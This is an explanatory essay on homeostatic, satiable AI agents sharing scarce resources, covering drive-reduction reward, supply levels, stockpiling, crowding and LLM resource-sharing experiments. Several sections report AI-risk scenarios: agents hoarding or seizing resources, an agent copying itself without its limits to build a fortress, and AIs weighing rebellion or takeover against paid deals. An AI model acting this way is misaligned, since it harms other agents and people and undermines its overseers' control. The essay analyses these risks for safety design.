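# Satiable AI agents when their combined needs exceed supply

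## Set points, deficits and three levels of supply

A satiable agent gains nothing from more of a resource once it has reached a certain level, its set point. Animals are roughly like this about food, water and warmth. Much of the writing on AI safety instead considers agents that maximise some quantity, for which more is always better. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that designers should make agents satiable, as animals are, because an agent that can have enough has less reason to go to extremes and can rest once it has what it needs. This applies to an agent that can reach its set points. But when several satiable agents share a supply smaller than their combined needs, some of them will stay below the level at which they would rest. What they do then depends on how much there is, who can get at it and how their designers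 built them.

### From the thermostat to reward

A thermostat is a simple device with a set point. It compares the room's temperature with this target and switches the heating on or off depending on the gap. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that an error triggers an action that reduces it. Hunger regulates the body's energy in a broadly similar way, and physiologists use the word homeostasis for how a body keeps such quantities within narrow bounds. An agent has a homeostatic objective if its goal is to keep the gaps between certain quantities and their set points small, so that too little and too much are both bad.

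A thermostat has one response to an error, wired in by its maker, but a hungry animal has to find out what to do. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin noted, among other weaknesses of older feedback models, that these could determine whether an animal should be motivated to eat but not how it would get to the food. They addressed this with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. A discount factor, written γ and usually set a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the further in the future it is.

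Ordinarily the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin took it from the agent's own internal state, following an idea of the psychologist Clark Hull, who held in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. A drive is a number that grows with distance from the set point and that the agent acts to reduce. The reward for an action is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

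r = β(D now − D next)

Here D is the drive and β is a positive constant that scales all rewards. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses β = 100 in a simulation where the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a meal adds 0.1. A meal that lifts an agent from −0.3 to −0.2 lowers its drive from 0.09 to 0.04, which gives a reward of 5. The same meal gives a reward of 1 if it lifts the agent from −0.1 to 0, and a reward of −1 if the agent was already at 0. The theory's central point, as stated in the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), is that food has no fixed reward value, so eating is rewarding when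 an agent is hungry and punishing when it is full.

The running example is an agent with a set point of 10 units a day. The units could be food, electricity or computing time. If the agent gets x units, its deficit is 10 − x, and its drive is the square of the deficit, (10 − x)². The agent fails if it gets less than its survival minimum of 5 units a day.

| Units received in a day | Deficit | Drive |
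|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

Squaring the deficit makes each unit's reward smaller than the last. With β = 1, the first unit of the day takes the drive from 100 to 81 and gives a reward of 19, while the tenth takes it from 1 to 0 and gives a reward of 1. If the drive were the deficit itself, all ten units would give the same reward. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula covers both cases: it raises the gap for each need to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. The running example has a single need, with n = 2 and m = 1. Keramati and Gutkin favour values of n above m, partly because hungrier rats keep working for longer when each new food pellet takes more effort to get than the last.

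The same curve makes the agent cautious. It prefers a sure 5 units, which leave it with a drive of 25, to a coin flip between 0 and 10 units, which leaves it with an average drive of 50. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise settled in the steadier of two compartments that gave the same amount on average. But the squared drive has no kink at 5 units, the agent's failure threshold. Given a choice between a sure 4 units and a coin flip between 0 and 8, the agent still takes the sure 4 (a drive of 36 against an average of 52). It then fails for certain, whereas the gamble would have saved it half the time. Reducing drive usually helps the agent survive, but at very low supplies it can make failure more likely.

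### A cap on reward, and its limits

Each reward is the difference between two drives, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added. Going from 0 units straight to 10 gives a total reward of 100. Going from 0 to 7, back to 5 and then up to 10 gives 91 − 16 + 25, which is also 100. An agent's total reward therefore cannot exceed the drive it started with, however long it continues. This is a large part of what people mean when they say that bounded needs are safer than open-ended ones.

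The cancelling also creates a problem. An agent that sits at 0 for nine steps and eats on the tenth collects the same 100 as one that eats at once, so without discounting it has no reason to hurry, even if waiting is dangerous. Discounting supplies the reason. With γ = 0.9, eating at once still pays 100 and waiting nine steps pays about 39. More generally, the discounted total over a long run comes to

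D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent can do nothing about D₀. The only way for it to raise the total is to lower the drives that follow, and the nearest ones weigh most. This is why Keramati and Gutkin can prove that seeking reward and staying close to the set point call for the same behaviour, and why the proof needs γ to be below 1.

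That result concerns the best possible behaviour under the reward, which a trained agent may not learn. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In addition to the task reward, the agents earned reward for relieving three needs, which they could satisfy by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had a shortcut, an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents without the shortcut learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, while agents with it did so in only 2 of 80. In the failed runs with the shortcut, the learning algorithm missed a higher reward. Relief could earn at most 0.75, and all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked had a solution that earned more. In a follow-up with a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the shortcut, agents learned the task in every run. Capping what an agent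 can gain from its needs therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to behave well under the cap.

Needs also recur, but in the original model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that no real body works like this, and they give their agent an internal state that drifts even when it does nothing. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, do the same with a simulated four-legged animal whose two nutrient stores run down over time. They train it to control its own joints and forage for both foods, using the drive-reduction reward plus small penalties for bad posture and wasted effort.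 The running example counts units *per day* because needs recur. Its agent needs only 10 units on any given day, but its total need grows without limit over time, reaching 3,650 units after a year.

### Enough, good enough and a little more

Two other designs sound equally modest, and people easily mix them up with satiable agents.

One is the satisficer, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe as an agent that searches for an option that meets some aspiration level and does not try to optimise. They trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon. In an early memo, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above that as very satisfactory, so $16,000 and $25,000 are classed the same. The seller would presumably prefer $25,000, but one reason Simon gives for classing them together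 is that offers often arrive one at a time. The seller must take or refuse each offer before seeing the next, which makes satisficing mainly a rule for when to stop looking.

A satisficer with a threshold of 7 units takes the first option it finds that meets the threshold, so it may take 40 units when 7 would do. The satiable agent in the running example distinguishes between these amounts. Its drive is 9 at 7 units and zero at 10, so at 40 the extra 30 units are at best useless. If its drive counts excess as well as deficit, they are harmful, because they raise the drive to 900 (30 squared). But the comparison does not always favour the satiable agent. If each agent has 7 units, the satisficer stops while the satiable agent keeps trying to get 3 more. Simon also lets the aspiration level fall when acceptable options are hard to find, whereas the set point in the running example stays at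 10 regardless (bodies can shift their set points ahead of predicted needs, which physiologists call allostasis). *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* documents a related line of work, which builds agents that fulfil goals in the form of constraints instead of maximising anything.

The other design has diminishing returns, so each further unit is worth less than the one before but always worth something. If the value of x units is the square root of x, the eleventh unit adds about 0.15 and the hundred-and-first about 0.05. As Petillo remarks in a forum comment, such an agent can always get a little more by going further. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) assigns set points to biological needs such as food and water, and diminishing returns to open-ended goals such as making money. In the paper's test environments, an agent loses points for too little or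 too much food, while gold coins keep adding to its score without limit. A practical AI agent could easily have both kinds of goal, which would make it satiable about some resources and not about others.

When 24 units are available, two satiable agents take 10 each and leave 4, whereas two agents with diminishing returns have a use for all 24. They would still have a use for every unit if the supply were 24,000.

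### Three levels of supply

For satiable agents, it makes sense to ask whether there is enough, and the answer depends on the sum of their set points and the sum of their survival minimums. Supply that is at or above the sum of the set points is enough for everyone. Supply below that sum is a shortage if it still covers every survival minimum. If supply is below the sum of the survival minimums, the shortage is severe and at least one agent must fail.

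Two agents like the one in the running example have combined thresholds of 20 and 10 units a day. A supply of 24 is enough, with 4 to spare. A supply of 14 is a shortage. The agents could have 7 each, which would leave both with a drive of 9 but still working. A supply of 8 is a severe shortage, because it is too small to give each agent 5. Somebody then has to choose whose needs to meet (triage), or leave it to chance or force.

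Now add a third agent of the same kind. The thresholds rise to 30 and 15.

| Supply per day | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 units | Enough | Shortage |
| 14 units | Shortage | Severe shortage |
| 8 units | Severe shortage | Severe shortage |

A supply of 14 units is plenty for one agent and can keep two going, but not three. Equal shares among three are about 4.7 units, below the survival minimum of 5, so all three fail. An unequal split can give at most two of them their 5. With a fixed supply, the number of agents therefore determines which level of supply they have. The choice of set points affects only the upper threshold. Setting them at 8 instead of 10 makes 16 units enough for two agents to reach their set points, but the survival minimums stay the same.

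The levels describe what a supply could support if someone divided it well, not how the agents will divide it. Suppose two agents share 14 units and one gets there first. It takes 10, reaches its set point and stops, as designed. The other gets the remaining 4, which is below its survival minimum, and fails. This was an ordinary shortage in which both could have survived, but nothing in the first agent's drive gave it a reason to stop at 7, or even at 9.

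### Bottlenecks and temporary gaps

A bottleneck can also leave an agent without what it needs, even when there is enough supply for all. In a bottleneck, one agent controls access to the supply, or only one agent can use it at a time.

Yoshida and Man built a small example of the first kind, modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has the food and at each step either eats a meal or passes one to the other, the Partner, which cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, an agent with High energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low, and a meal restores it to High. Keeping both agents at High would take roughly one meal every five steps, and the Possessor has one available at every step, so food is abundant. Yet a Possessor that learned only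 from its own drive rarely passed any, because eating guarantees it High energy at the next step, while passing a meal carries the one in ten chance of a drop.

The set-up has only two energy levels, so the Possessor cannot overeat and an unneeded meal does it no harm. But sharing did not emerge from self-regulation alone even in a second version, where energy varies continuously and overeating raises the drive. More food would not have helped the Partner in either version, because it had no access to the food. Pihlakas's test environments also score sharing by access, giving an agent a cooperation point each time it lets another agent get at the resource.

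An example of the second kind of bottleneck is two robots sharing a charging dock that delivers one unit an hour to one robot at a time. In 24 hours, the dock can give each robot the 10 units it needs if they take turns. But if both work by day and can dock only during the same twelve hours of the night, the dock can deliver only 12 of the 20 units they need, so there is a real shortage even if they take turns.

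A gap in supply is temporary if it ends before an agent fails. In the food-sharing runs, an agent could spend nine steps in a row at Low energy and still recover with a single meal, but a tenth step ended the run. In the version with continuous energy, an agent loses 0.003 energy at each step and the run ends if its energy falls below −1, so an agent that starts at its set point of 0 can last about 330 steps without eating. The longest gap that still counts as temporary therefore depends on the agent's reserves as much as on the supply.

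The running example has no reserves beyond the day. If two agents get nothing until the evening and then 20 units, each can still end the day at 10, after some hours of high drive. If they get nothing today and 40 units tomorrow, the average is still 20 a day, but both fail today unless they saved something from yesterday.

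## Do bounded needs prevent conflict?

Agents that can have enough would seem to have little to fight about. The argument for peace has three steps:

1. Each agent wants no more of a resource than its set point.
2. So an agent at its set point gains nothing by taking from another.
3. So satiable agents leave one another alone.

Pihlakas argues more broadly that an agent close to its target has little left to gain from that goal, so each goal has lower stakes than it would for a maximiser. Pihlakas expects such agents to be less greedy, because capturing every resource would not bring them endless reward, and to find sharing easier. Any harm they do cause is also less likely to spread to whole nations. Pihlakas regards homeostasis as one of several properties that a safe agent must have.

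Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Step 2 is about agents that have reached their set points, while step 3 is about all satiable agents, including those still below them. The argument also requires that there be enough for every agent to reach its set point and that each can access its share. Two agents with 24 units between them can meet these conditions, but with 14 units, at least one must be below its set point, so step 2 does not apply to it.

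Pihlakas also notes that a goal built from squared deviations is bounded only from above. This bound stops an agent from wanting ever more, but the agent's motivation to get what it lacks still grows with the deficit.

Mallen makes a similar point about hunger in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), which proposes that AI developers grant their systems any unintended wants that are easy to meet. A hungry person can be good, but almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do it. Mallen adds that a hungry dog may work harder for its trainer as long as the trainer is its best source of food, but is less useful than a fed dog if there is spilled food nearby.

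### Taking from an equal

Suppose two agents share 14 units equally, so each has 7 units and a drive of 9. If one takes a unit from the other, the taker has 8 units and its drive falls from 9 to 4. The victim has 6 units and its drive rises from 9 to 16. Their combined drive rises from 18 to 20, but the victim's loss does not affect the taker's drive.

Taking a second unit lowers the taker's drive by 3 and raises the victim's by 9. Taking a third lowers the taker's drive by 1 and raises the victim's by 11. The taker now has 10 units and stops, but losing the third unit leaves the victim with 4, which is below its survival minimum of 5, so it fails.

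This assumes that taking carries no penalty, but it usually requires effort or risks injury. If the penalty is 2 points per unit, the third unit is no longer worth taking, so the taker stops at 9 and the victim survives on 5. At 4 points per unit the taker stops after one unit, and above 5 it takes nothing. Even a small penalty can therefore prevent the worst outcome, because the taker gains less from each unit as it approaches its set point.

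By contrast, a linear maximiser gains 1 point from every unit, however many it already has. If it loses less than 1 point for each unit it takes, it takes everything the other agent has, and if it loses more, it takes nothing. A larger supply does not make it take less. The table compares the two kinds of agent when two agents of the same kind start with equal shares and lose no points by taking.

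| Total supply | Each has | Satiable agent's gain from the first unit taken | Most a satiable agent would take | Maximiser's gain from the first unit taken | Most a maximiser would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 14 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two kinds of agent don't score points on a common scale, but the amounts they take are comparable. When the supply is 20 units, the satiable agent takes nothing and the maximiser takes everything. The difference narrows as the supply shrinks, and it disappears at 10 units, where the satiable agent can use all 5 of the other's units. Bounded needs limit when agents have a reason to take from each other and how much they take, but they don't remove that reason, and they limit it least when supply is lowest.

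How often satiable agents face a shortage depends on how high their set points are. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI can be satiable without being easy to satisfy. One that needed a whole solar system might see humans as competitors for it. They also argue that an agent can ruin others without wanting anything from them, as humans do when they destroy chimpanzees' habitat for land and wood. A designer who controls the set point can choose a low one, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about AIs with strange and complicated goals that nobody chose.

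### Stockpiling

So far each agent has considered only today. Suppose two agents each need 10 units a day and share a supply of 24, but each thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will get nothing tomorrow. If the supply fails, the first stored unit would cut tomorrow's drive from 100 to 81, a saving of 19 points, or 1.9 on average given the one in ten chance. The tenth stored unit still saves 0.1 on average, so each agent has a use for 20 units today. If it also considers the chance of two empty days in a row, it has a use for 30, and so on. Each further day of stored units protects against a less likely shortage, so its value shrinks but never reaches zero.

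Pihlakas treats making money as an open-ended goal and accepts that building up guarantees against future risks can be one too. The threat of failure may also push an agent to build up such guarantees. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* analyses a survival bandit, a repeated choice between uncertain options that can end early if the agent's resources run out. This threat makes a rational agent more cautious in some conditions and more reckless in others. It can also set the agent at odds with the person it works for, who may not face the same threat.

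The usual reply is that stored goods spoil, take up space and need guarding. If these drawbacks take 0.6 points off the value of storing each unit, the agents in the example stop at seven stored units each, since the seventh saves 0.7 points and the eighth only 0.5. They could still use 34 units on the first day instead of 20, so a supply of 24 would fall short. This shortage is mild and brief, though. If each agent has eaten its 10 units and stored 2, taking a stored unit from the other is worth about 0.9 points after subtracting the 0.6 for storage, compared with 5 in the 14-unit shortage. The 4 spare units a day would fill both reserves within four days, and after that the agents would need little more than their usual 20 a day.

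A more dependable supply can remove the reason to store at all. If the chance of an empty day is one in fifty, the first stored unit saves only 0.38 points on average, which is less than it costs to keep. This fits an example that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough air don't keep adding to a stock of oxygen canisters. (Animals, too, often carry larger reserves when food is unpredictable.)

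Penalties for excess are another remedy, but they don't discourage hoarding if they apply only to consumption. An agent that needs 10 units is then worse off if it consumes 12, but not if it consumes 10 and stores another 50. To discourage hoarding, a designer also has to penalise or limit what agents claim or hold.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports simulations of such limits. Language-model agents, each with a known true need, requested amounts from a common resource under different rules. The overclaim ratio measures how far requests exceeded true need. The results below are for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with total welfare as the objective.

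| Rule | Mean overclaim ratio | Mean efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Visible cap | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Visible cap and a norm of requesting only what one needs | 0 | 0.93 |
| Hidden cap | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Congestion pricing (a higher price when demand is high) | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Even when their objective was total welfare, the agents asked for far more than they needed if no rule limited them. Every rule reduced this sharply, though the rule that eliminated overclaiming was not the most efficient one. Showing agents a cap can also lead them to ask for the full amount it allows. When the true need was below 30 units, agents pursuing total welfare asked for exactly the cap in 16 of 256 decisions if they could see it, and in 2 of 256 if they couldn't. The ranking of the rules is weaker evidence than the large drop under every rule, because the researchers compared the rules after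 the fact and treat the comparison as descriptive.

### How much certainty is enough?

An agent that has all the resources it needs could still lose them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that is never quite certain it has reached its goal will keep spending resources to become more certain. Their example is an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could always check the colour again, or build more defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue.

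In the running example, suppose an agent has the 10 units it needs but faces a 1% chance of losing them all, which adds 1 point to its expected drive. Cutting the risk to 0.1% removes 0.9 points, and cutting it to 0.01% removes another 0.09. If making the cuts adds nothing to its drive, the agent will keep reducing the risk forever. If making each tenfold cut itself adds 0.5 points, the agent will make the first cut and stop.

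Pihlakas answers that a well-designed agent treats walls and other safeguards as subject to diminishing returns and balances them against its other goals. It should even limit its own safety checks, since an agent with an unlimited duty to verify that it is harmless could use all its resources on verification. But balancing helps only while some other goal is unmet. Once all the others are at their set points, a saving of 0.09 is the best improvement the agent can still make, and it will stop only if its own objective counts the use of effort and resources as a loss.

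A desire for certainty can also favour peace, because fighting is risky. Suppose the two agents have 7 units each and a fight moves 3 units from the loser to the winner. The winner ends with a drive of 0 and the loser with 36, whereas both stay at 9 if they don't fight. A fight lowers an agent's expected drive only if its chance of winning is above 75%. At most one agent can have a chance that high, but both can believe they do. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions that AI systems may attempt a takeover because they overestimate their chances.

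In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill make a safety proposal out of this kind of caution. They suggest training AIs to value wealth roughly according to the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The value of $100 is about 0.63 and that of $394 is about 0.98, and no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. Such an AI isn't strictly satiable, since it always prefers a little more, but the ceiling has much the same effect. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Spread out over time, with the AI discounting future payments by 10% a year, $394 amounts to about 10 cents a day.

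Such deals depend on the AI thinking that humans are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the deals would fail with an AI that was almost certain to win. They hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful AIs, which could help align later ones. They also consider an AI that wants to take over to make the long-run future less uncertain, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. In Thornley and MacAskill's analysis, paying the AI slightly more is enough to outweigh this motive.

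### Copies

A satiable agent that wants no more than 10 units for itself may still benefit from creating copies, which could guard its store or fetch supplies while it rests. If each copy has its own set point of 10 units, total need can grow without limit as the number of copies increases. A supply of 24 units is enough for two agents but is a severe shortage for five, whose survival minimums total 25.

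How fast the total grows depends on what the copies care about. Thornley and MacAskill distinguish two extremes. If each copy values a payment to another copy as much as one to itself, a single payment of 10 cents a day satisfies them all. If each cares only about its own payment, satisfying a million copies costs $100,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy as a precaution, and argue that this is affordable because a day's work by an AI capable of rebelling is worth far more than 10 cents. This answers the objection when money can buy more of what the copies need, but not when they all depend on a charging dock with a fixed output.

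When supply is fixed, the remedy is to limit the number of agents. One rule allows a new copy only if another 10 units a day are available to support it, so a supply of 24 units a day supports two agents. Another rule makes the original feed the copy from its own share. If an agent splits its 10 units equally with a copy, its drive rises from 0 to 25, so it will make the copy only if the copy brings in enough to make up for the increase. Both rules require someone to notice when an agent copies itself.

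A satiable agent may also create a copy of itself that lacks its limits. A commenter on Pihlakas's article describes an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is "lazy", meaning that all thought and action lower its utility. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress to protect the bin. But with little effort, it could rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes it lazy, and let the copy build the fortress.

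Pihlakas agrees that this could happen but disputes that it would burden the original so little. The original would be accountable for whatever its copy did, and a properly built copy would share the original's other needs, so it would have to consider the harm an enormous fortress might do to those needs. This reply covers properly built agents, but gives no reason to expect an agent whose only goal is paperclips to build its copies that way. Another commenter supports homeostatic designs for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed, provided they don't make many clones.

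### One preference without a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one insatiable preference among many is enough to make an AI insatiable as a whole. A person who wants oxygen and also to improve the world stops seeking oxygen once there is plenty, but keeps looking for ways to improve the world.

Suppose the agents in the running example also have a slight liking for the resource, worth 0.1 points a unit however much they have. At 7 units, the next unit is worth 5.1 points instead of 5. At 10 units, the next unit and every one after it are worth 0.1 instead of nothing. Like agents with diminishing returns, these agents have a use for any supply, however large. The liking determines what they do when there is plenty, but it hardly matters in a shortage, so a test that only observed them in a shortage could easily miss it.

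Mallen describes the same effect in an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. Once developers have satisfied the easy 90%, the AI acts roughly as if it were entirely ambitious, except that it still has something to lose if they catch it. For the agents with the slight liking, losing a day's supply means losing about 100 points, so a 1% chance of this punishment is an expected loss of about 1 point, which is what ten extra units are worth. They would take that risk to steal a hundred units, but not nine.

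If the liking had a ceiling of 0.5 points in total, no theft would justify a 1% risk of losing a day's supply, however much the agent could steal. Diminishing returns without a ceiling, which Pihlakas recommends for open-ended goals, protect less well because a large enough theft could still be worth the risk.

Designers can cap only the preferences they know about, so Mallen thinks that meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences is probably a bad idea if it otherwise wants power, and possibly a very good one if it otherwise wants to help. Thornley and MacAskill suggest capping how much an AI values resources. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so this cap should also restrain goals that developers never discovered. They report early experiments in which language models learned to be risk-averse at low stakes and remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse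 at astronomically high ones. But the models had no real opportunity to seize power in these experiments, and no developer can safely train an AI on one.

### Are homeostatic agents better neighbours?

In a forum discussion, a defender of homeostatic agents argued that they are better to deal with than unbounded ones because it is easier to predict when they will turn on you. A homeostatic agent might do so during a temporary shortage, or if it was thirsty and you stood between it and water. An unbounded maximiser might cooperate for decades and then betray you because it predicted 0.01% more paperclips in the long run. The defender therefore expected homeostatic agents to do well wherever cooperation is an advantage. This claim is weaker than step 3 of the argument for peace, since it allows for conflict in a shortage.

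A critic replied that a homeostatic agent that tries to reduce the chance of future imbalance is really an unbounded maximiser, while one that doesn't reacts only to current conditions and can't be very powerful. The defender answered that the agent could act when it predicts a state outside its acceptable range and stop once the prediction is back inside. Avoiding future imbalance would then be one of several drives, with a threshold.

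The dispute depends on whether the agent has a threshold below which it ignores risk. The squared drive has no such threshold. An agent that minimises its expected drive gains from every reduction in risk, as in the calculation about certainty, so the critic is right about that design unless effort counts against the gain. But a designer could build an agent that ignores any risk of shortage below, say, 5%. Such an agent is not effectively a maximiser, and it can still plan far ahead when it predicts a risk above 5%.

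Another critic objected that predictable agents are easy to exploit. An opponent can manipulate the quantities they try to maintain, or the signals they use to measure them, which makes them a poor choice for fighting a war or keeping order. For example, a rival could repeatedly impose risks of 4% on an agent with a known threshold of 5% without provoking a response. The defender pointed out that a maximiser can also be exploited wherever its model of the world is wrong. That is true, but the trade-off remains, because a known threshold makes an agent easy for its neighbours to live with and also lets a hostile neighbour know how far it can go.

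The participants also disagreed about which kind of agent would last. One expected competition between developers, and between the AIs themselves, to favour agents that pursue survival single-mindedly. The defender agreed that agents that try to survive will tend to succeed, but saw no reason why a further, limitless goal would help them. Others thought that a maximiser could imitate a homeostatic agent and stop only when a rare opportunity came up. The defender doubted that training would produce this, because behaviour that helps only on rare occasions gets little reinforcement and is unlikely to become sophisticated.

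## Competition without fighting: crowding and overload

Satiable agents can ruin one another just by drawing on the same supply, even if none takes a unit that another holds. In *An outline of the dynamics of animal populations*, the entomologist Nicholson (1954) distinguished two ways animals compete for something scarce. In scramble competition, each animal takes what it can reach and all end up with less. Cows on a shared pasture compete this way because none can keep the others off the grass. In contest competition, winners get what they need and losers get little or nothing.

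### Nicholson's blowflies

Nicholson kept laboratory populations of the Australian sheep blowfly. A female needs a meal before she can lay eggs, and the larvae that hatch must eat a minimum amount to become adults.

In one experiment, adult flies had as much food as they wanted, while all the larvae shared 50 grams a day. The well-fed females laid so many eggs that the larvae ran short of food, and almost all of them died before maturing. With few young flies to replace the old ones, the adult population shrank and laid fewer eggs, until there were so few larvae that each had plenty of food. Many then matured, the adult population rose, and the cycle began again, although the food supply had never changed.

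In another experiment, Nicholson limited the adults' food as well. Hungry females lay fewer eggs, so fewer larvae had to share their food, and the population grew to about the size the food could support.

A scramble is wasteful because larvae that will die before maturing still eat some of the food. Fifty grams of food could bring a certain number of larvae to maturity, but if many more share it, most of it goes to larvae that never mature. The few survivors live because the shares are unequal, so some larvae get more than the minimum they need to mature.

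Food shortage also harms the larvae that survive it. *The relationship between larval and adult size of the Australian sheep blowfly* (Webber, 1955) reports that starved larvae grow into smaller adults that lay fewer eggs. In the terms of the running example, they survive with a deficit.

In *Parameter evolution in a laboratory insect population*, Stokes, Gurney and colleagues reanalysed Nicholson's measurements and concluded that the fly population had evolved from instability to stability during the experiment, in a way that natural selection could explain.

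### How every agent can fail at once

Three agents that split 14 units equally are in a scramble too: all three fail, although the supply could keep two of them going.

The effect is easier to see with a larger supply, so the table assumes 100 units a day. In the scramble, the agents share equally, up to 10 units each. In the contest, each winner takes 10 units and the losers get nothing.

| Agents | Share in a scramble | Survivors of a scramble | Survivors of a contest |
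|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 6.67 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 21 | 4.76 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |

The scramble is the better arrangement for up to 20 agents, because it keeps them all running on a reduced share, but with 21 agents it becomes the worst possible arrangement.

This can happen without hostile intent from any of the 21 agents. Each takes less than half of its set point, and none blocks another or gains from another's failure. The newcomer reduces each of the others' share by only 0.24 units, which would hardly matter if they weren't already at their survival minimum. A safety test of each agent alone would show no problem.

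### Supplies that regrow

Some supplies, such as fish stocks and pastures, regrow from whatever users leave behind. Suppose a store holds at most 100 units, and each night the remaining stock grows by a quarter. Two agents can each take their 10 units a day forever, because the 80 units they leave grow back to 100.

Three agents take 30 units on the first day and leave 70, which grow to 87.5. If they keep taking 30, the store holds 71.9 units on the third morning, 52.3 on the fourth and 27.9 on the fifth. They eat all of that, about 9.3 units each, so nothing is left to regrow for the sixth day.

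For the first four days, every agent reaches its set point and ends the day with a drive of zero. Their drives respond to what they have eaten, so an agent guided only by its drive gets almost no warning that the store is running out. The store is nearly empty by the time the agent has a deficit.

Each day, the agents can take a fifth of the morning's stock without leaving less for the next morning. On the first day this is 20 units, or 6.67 each, which is an ordinary shortage. By the third morning, after two days of full meals, it is only 14.4 units, less than the 15 that three agents need to survive, so the shortage has become severe. Three maximisers would have done worse, since they could have emptied the store on the first day, but the agents' bounded needs only slowed the collapse.

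*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger for AI agents that manage parts of an energy system and draw water from one reservoir. Each agent's withdrawals make sense for its own task, but together they can exceed what the reservoir can sustain. An agent that holds back soon loses out to others that don't, so the paper recommends limits that a shared governance framework enforces on all the agents.

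### Four agents and two units

Overload is a faster version of the same problem. The standard model is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. A bar is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded, and everyone has to decide whether to go without knowing who else will.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave this problem to groups of three or four language-model agents. In each round, an agent could request one unit from a system with a capacity of one or two. If the requests were within capacity, each requesting agent got its unit. Otherwise the system overloaded and no agent got one. The agents couldn't communicate, but their prompts gave the capacity, the number of agents and the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds. Some prompts also gave the agent a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. Mori and Johnson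 did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

The agents were compared with random choice, in which each agent makes a request with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units, that probability is one half.

| Agents and capacity | Who decides | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 2 units | Coin flips | 31.25% |
| 4 agents, 2 units | Smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
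| 4 agents, 2 units | Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |
| 3 agents, 1 unit | Random choice (one in three) | 25.9% |
| 3 agents, 1 unit | Larger models, all cautious | 25.0% |
| 3 agents, 1 unit | Larger models, all contrarian | 70.0% |
| 3 agents, 1 unit | Larger models, all trend-following | 81.0% |
| 3 agents, 1 unit | Larger models, all optimistic | 89.0% |

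Mori and Johnson's main explanation is that similar models reason alike and so make their requests at the same time. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and the choices of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of requests is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For four coin-flippers, this is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. When they always choose alike, all four request a unit in half of the rounds and none does in the other half, so nobody ever gets one.

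But correlation can't fully explain the overloads. Overloading a supply of two units takes at least three requests, so a 72.5% overload rate means the larger models averaged at least 2.2 requests a round. That average exceeds the supply, though the models may also have tended to make requests at the same time. The optimistic agents had the most overloads, yet their choices were almost uncorrelated.

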